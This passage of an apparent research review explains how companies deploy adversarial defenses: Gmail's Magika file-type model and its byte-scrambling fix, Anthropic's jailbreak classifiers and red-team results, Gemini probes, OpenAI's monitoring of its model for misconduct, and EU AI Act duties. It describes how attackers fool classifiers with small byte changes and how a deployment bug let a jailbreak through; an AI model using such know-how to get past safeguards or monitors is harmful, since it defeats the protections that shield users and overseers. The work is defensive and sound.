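A few large companies have put adversarial defenses into products and published what they did. If the five explanations are right, these companies should have had things that most organizations lack, such as a credible attacker, a team responsible for defending the model, expert staff and a defense that honest users barely notice. Practitioners at other organizations often have no explicit requirement to defend their models, but laws and standards could create one.

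### A file-type model in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. After a quick search for known malicious code, software identifies the type of each file and sends it to a scanner for that type, because running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. It reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end.

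*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, showed how a malware author could mislead Magika, the model Gmail used to identify file types. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Gmail was running the version Google had published, so an attacker could download it and calculate which bytes to change. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90% of the time, and the files still worked.

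With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent an altered malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and it arrived. To make delivery more likely, they had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect. They also removed the ".pdf" ending because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Without that ending, some recipients' computers would not know how to open the file.

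The researchers then tried several defenses. Retraining the model from a different random starting point cut the success rate of the ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained several substitute models could regain most of the difference. Robust training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. The researchers dropped robust training, partly because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users. Practitioners in the interviews had raised the same objection, though most had not tried the defense.

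The defense that Google put into production scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them. It uses a secret key to apply one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs many rounds, to each block of 16 bytes. Engineers train the production model on the scrambled bytes. An attacker can download the public version of Magika but cannot reproduce the scrambling, so changes that fool the public version seldom fool the production model. More rounds would hide the data better but make it too hard for the model to learn from. According to the researchers, one round does not greatly reduce accuracy and adds less than a microsecond per file.

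An attacker with 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the defended model. That is a large improvement, but 50 bytes may not trouble a malware author much, because nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment and many formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes in or near the parts that Magika reads. The test also covered only attacks developed on substitute models. An attacker who experiments on the production system can do better, and an insider with the key could still defeat the defense. The researchers wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the pipeline and did not claim to have solved the problem.

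Google had plenty of expertise before this study and faced definite attackers in malware authors, yet Gmail used Magika undefended. Magika's developers had said openly that they had not designed it to resist attacks, and Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools. Knowing in general that such attacks exist was evidently not enough to prompt a defense. Gmail added one after researchers demonstrated an attack on the production system and worked with the product team on a fix.

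### Guardrails that AI developers run on their own products

Developers of language models defend them against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide harmful help despite its safety training. Anthropic's guardrails for its Claude models, called Constitutional Classifiers, mainly block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To build them, Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed and forbidden, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains filters on the examples.

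*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of the defense refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for customers. About 183 people seriously tried to break it, over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten target questions.

An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Part of the drop in refusals from the prototype seems to have come from narrowing the task to chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

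In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then greatly reduced the computation the system needs. They compared four designs. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
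|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, large filter for about 10% of exchanges | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, large filter for about 5.5% of exchanges | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings come mainly from running the large filter less often. If the first check uses *c*₁ of compute per exchange, the second uses *c*₂, and a share *p* of exchanges goes on to the second, the average compute per exchange is *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂. In the third design, the small filter uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large filter's compute. The fourth design replaces the small filter with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers Claude already computes while writing an answer. The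 probe adds almost no compute, so the average falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the third design's.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that extra computing fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and refusals of harmless queries from 0.38% to 0.05%. The computing figure is consistent with the table. The refusal figures are less comparable, because the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries when Cunningham and colleagues tested it on production traffic. Measured that way, refusals fell by about a third rather than 87%. The final system refuses about one query in 2,000, and some of those may be real attacks.

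There is weaker evidence that the newer design is also harder to break. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected to find three or four, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Google also uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. Checking every exchange with a comparable language model could double the cost of the service, whereas their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to a language model gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the margin of error was wide. Kramár and colleagues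 concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them, so the probes are better evidence that a cheap filter can catch ordinary misuse than that it can stop a determined expert.

Companies will sometimes deploy a safeguard that needs a lot of computing power if they consider the risk serious enough. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misbehavior whenever the model uses tools, and that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant computing power. The monitoring looks for misconduct by the model rather than by an attacker.

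### What the adopters have in common

The teams at Gmail, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a specific attacker in mind and colleagues who study attacks on models professionally. Their companies also controlled the model and the product around it. A company that rents a language model doesn't control the model, so it could not copy the probes.

Control of the whole product matters because a good filter can fail if it is installed carelessly. During Anthropic's test, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was an error in the deployment software, which briefly kept sending text after the filter had flagged it. A team responsible only for the filter might have missed the error.

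The finished defenses also had little effect on honest users. Google's researchers rejected robust training because it reduced accuracy, and Anthropic had to rework a prototype that refused almost half of all traffic. These cases support the explanation that practitioners avoid defenses because of their drawbacks, but they also show that a company can greatly reduce the drawbacks of a first version if it keeps working on it. Few of the practitioners interviewed had the time or staff to do that.

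Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also worked under a mandate, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a set of commitments to reduce the risks of its own models. The Gmail study mentions no comparable requirement, so a mandate may not be necessary when someone has just shown that an attack works.

These examples do not prove which advantage mattered most, because companies that had the same advantages but deployed no defense would have had none to write about.

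The literature may also understate adoption. Zhang points out that companies have good reason to protect their models but little reason to publish how. One review of model stealing found no industry defenses for several types of attack, which might mean that none exist or that companies keep them private. Even Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for security reasons.

Secrecy probably distorts the interviews and anonymous surveys less, since participants could mention a defense without describing it. But they may not know about some of the defenses they benefit from. A firm that builds a product on Claude gets Anthropic's filters without installing anything, so its developers could truthfully say they had implemented no defense.

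### What laws and official guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that models be defended against the attacks discussed in the interviews. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning organizations that develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, so a bank that built its own credit model would normally be covered.

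*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, lists data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article does not prescribe any particular defense, such as robust training or query monitoring. A bank could probably comply by monitoring queries and documenting why robust training is not worthwhile for its model, but it would find it much harder to justify making no assessment. Evtimov and colleagues recommended a similar approach on practical grounds.

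No high-risk system has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for credit assessment and similar uses, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that launched a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for years without complying. It is debatable whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

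The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. The duty that covers the credit model would therefore not apply to the card fraud filter from the earlier example, even though criminals try to fool the filter every day and attack the credit model less often. Banks have their own reasons to defend such a filter, but the Act would not require them to.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to align the legal terms with those of machine learning research. Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks, but Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. A company might reasonably assign the cybersecurity requirements to its security team, which cannot retrain a model. This could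 recreate the confusion over responsibility that practitioners described.

Two other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists prompt guardrails and content filters as examples of safeguards, and states that providers should account for attempts to get around them. This comes close to requiring developers of image generators to deploy an adversarial defense.

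Government guidance is mostly voluntary. Under the UK's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, developers should consider attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference when they assess threats. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code. In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework includes adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns.

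| Rule | Who must follow it | When it applies | Does it demand a particular defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but it names the attacks |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | No, but it requires testing against attacks |
| AI Act, ban on abusive sexual images | Providers and organizations that use the systems | Since December 2026 | No, but guardrails are among the examples |
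| UK code of practice | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Since January 2025 | No |
| NIST framework | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Since January 2023 | No |

Voluntary guidance alone does not seem to produce many defenses. Most security chiefs in the IANS survey were aligning with NIST's framework, but few had defenses against prompt injection. Binding law might do more, although the survey by Boenisch and colleagues suggests that the EU's data protection law had little effect. Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for measures against attacks "where appropriate", which a data scientist can't act on without further instructions, so much will depend on the technical standards for that article. If the standards require a provider to test a model against adversarial examples and report the result, a manager can assign that task. If they only require a risk management process, companies may produce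 documents rather than defenses.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mink and colleagues propose changes that a company could make without waiting for a law. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary software security, and they cite no study that tested any of the changes on a machine learning team.

Security champions are among the best-supported measures. These are development team members who promote security among their colleagues, often without a formal title. In earlier studies of software companies, champions raised awareness, got developers talking to security staff and helped bring in protective measures. An enthusiastic data scientist could plausibly raise awareness and start those conversations in machine learning. It is less certain that they could help bring in defenses, because a software champion can usually point colleagues to an established fix, while a data scientist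 who proposes robust training has to defend a loss of accuracy. Mink and colleagues acknowledge that champions may lack the expertise or resources to build defenses.

They therefore also recommend hiring a specialist in machine learning security or, where that is too expensive, having someone on the security team who understands models. A survey of app developers found that those who worked with security experts updated their apps for security reasons more often, though fewer than a quarter had access to an expert. Google's case also supports this recommendation, since its specialists worked directly with the product team. Some large companies have recently created senior posts for AI security, but a specialist who has no influence over the product may achieve as little as the red teams in China did.

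Software research also supports assigning responsibility for security explicitly. When security is nobody's assigned duty, other tasks gradually displace it. Mink and colleagues suggest setting aside time for security checks at each stage of development, so that data engineers and data scientists share the work instead of leaving it all to one expert. That would suit cases such as the poisoned loan records in the earlier example.

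Participants themselves wanted defenses in the libraries and cloud services they already used. P10 thought that a mention in TensorFlow, a popular library, would spread the word quickly. Research on ordinary software supports part of this idea:

- Android developers who could consult only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote less secure code than those who had official documentation or books.
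- Poor documentation and a lack of examples made code that used encryption libraries less secure.
- Developers were more likely to adopt a security tool if they heard about it from somebody they trusted, especially a colleague.

But encryption is easier to package than most adversarial defenses. A library can encrypt passwords the same way for every customer, whereas robust training requires a data scientist to decide which changes an attacker could make to a particular model's inputs. Query limits and checks on incoming files are better suited to packaging. Google's researchers published the code of their scrambling defense alongside Magika, which helps other users of that model, but they were unsure whether the defense would work for harder tasks.

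Mink and colleagues propose adding adversarial machine learning to required introductory courses, with practical material on defenses as well as attacks. They cite studies in which showing software developers real vulnerabilities encouraged them to think more about security. It is doubtful that thinking more about security leads to defenses, given the password experiments and the survey by Grosse and colleagues described earlier. Courses also work slowly, since a student who takes one this year may not influence a company's models for several years.

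For companies that want to act sooner, Mink and colleagues recommend light monitoring of deployed models, which would help managers see whether anyone is attacking them. Monitoring also creates a risk, because the logs can contain sensitive data. A bank that logged every loan application, for example, would have to protect those records.
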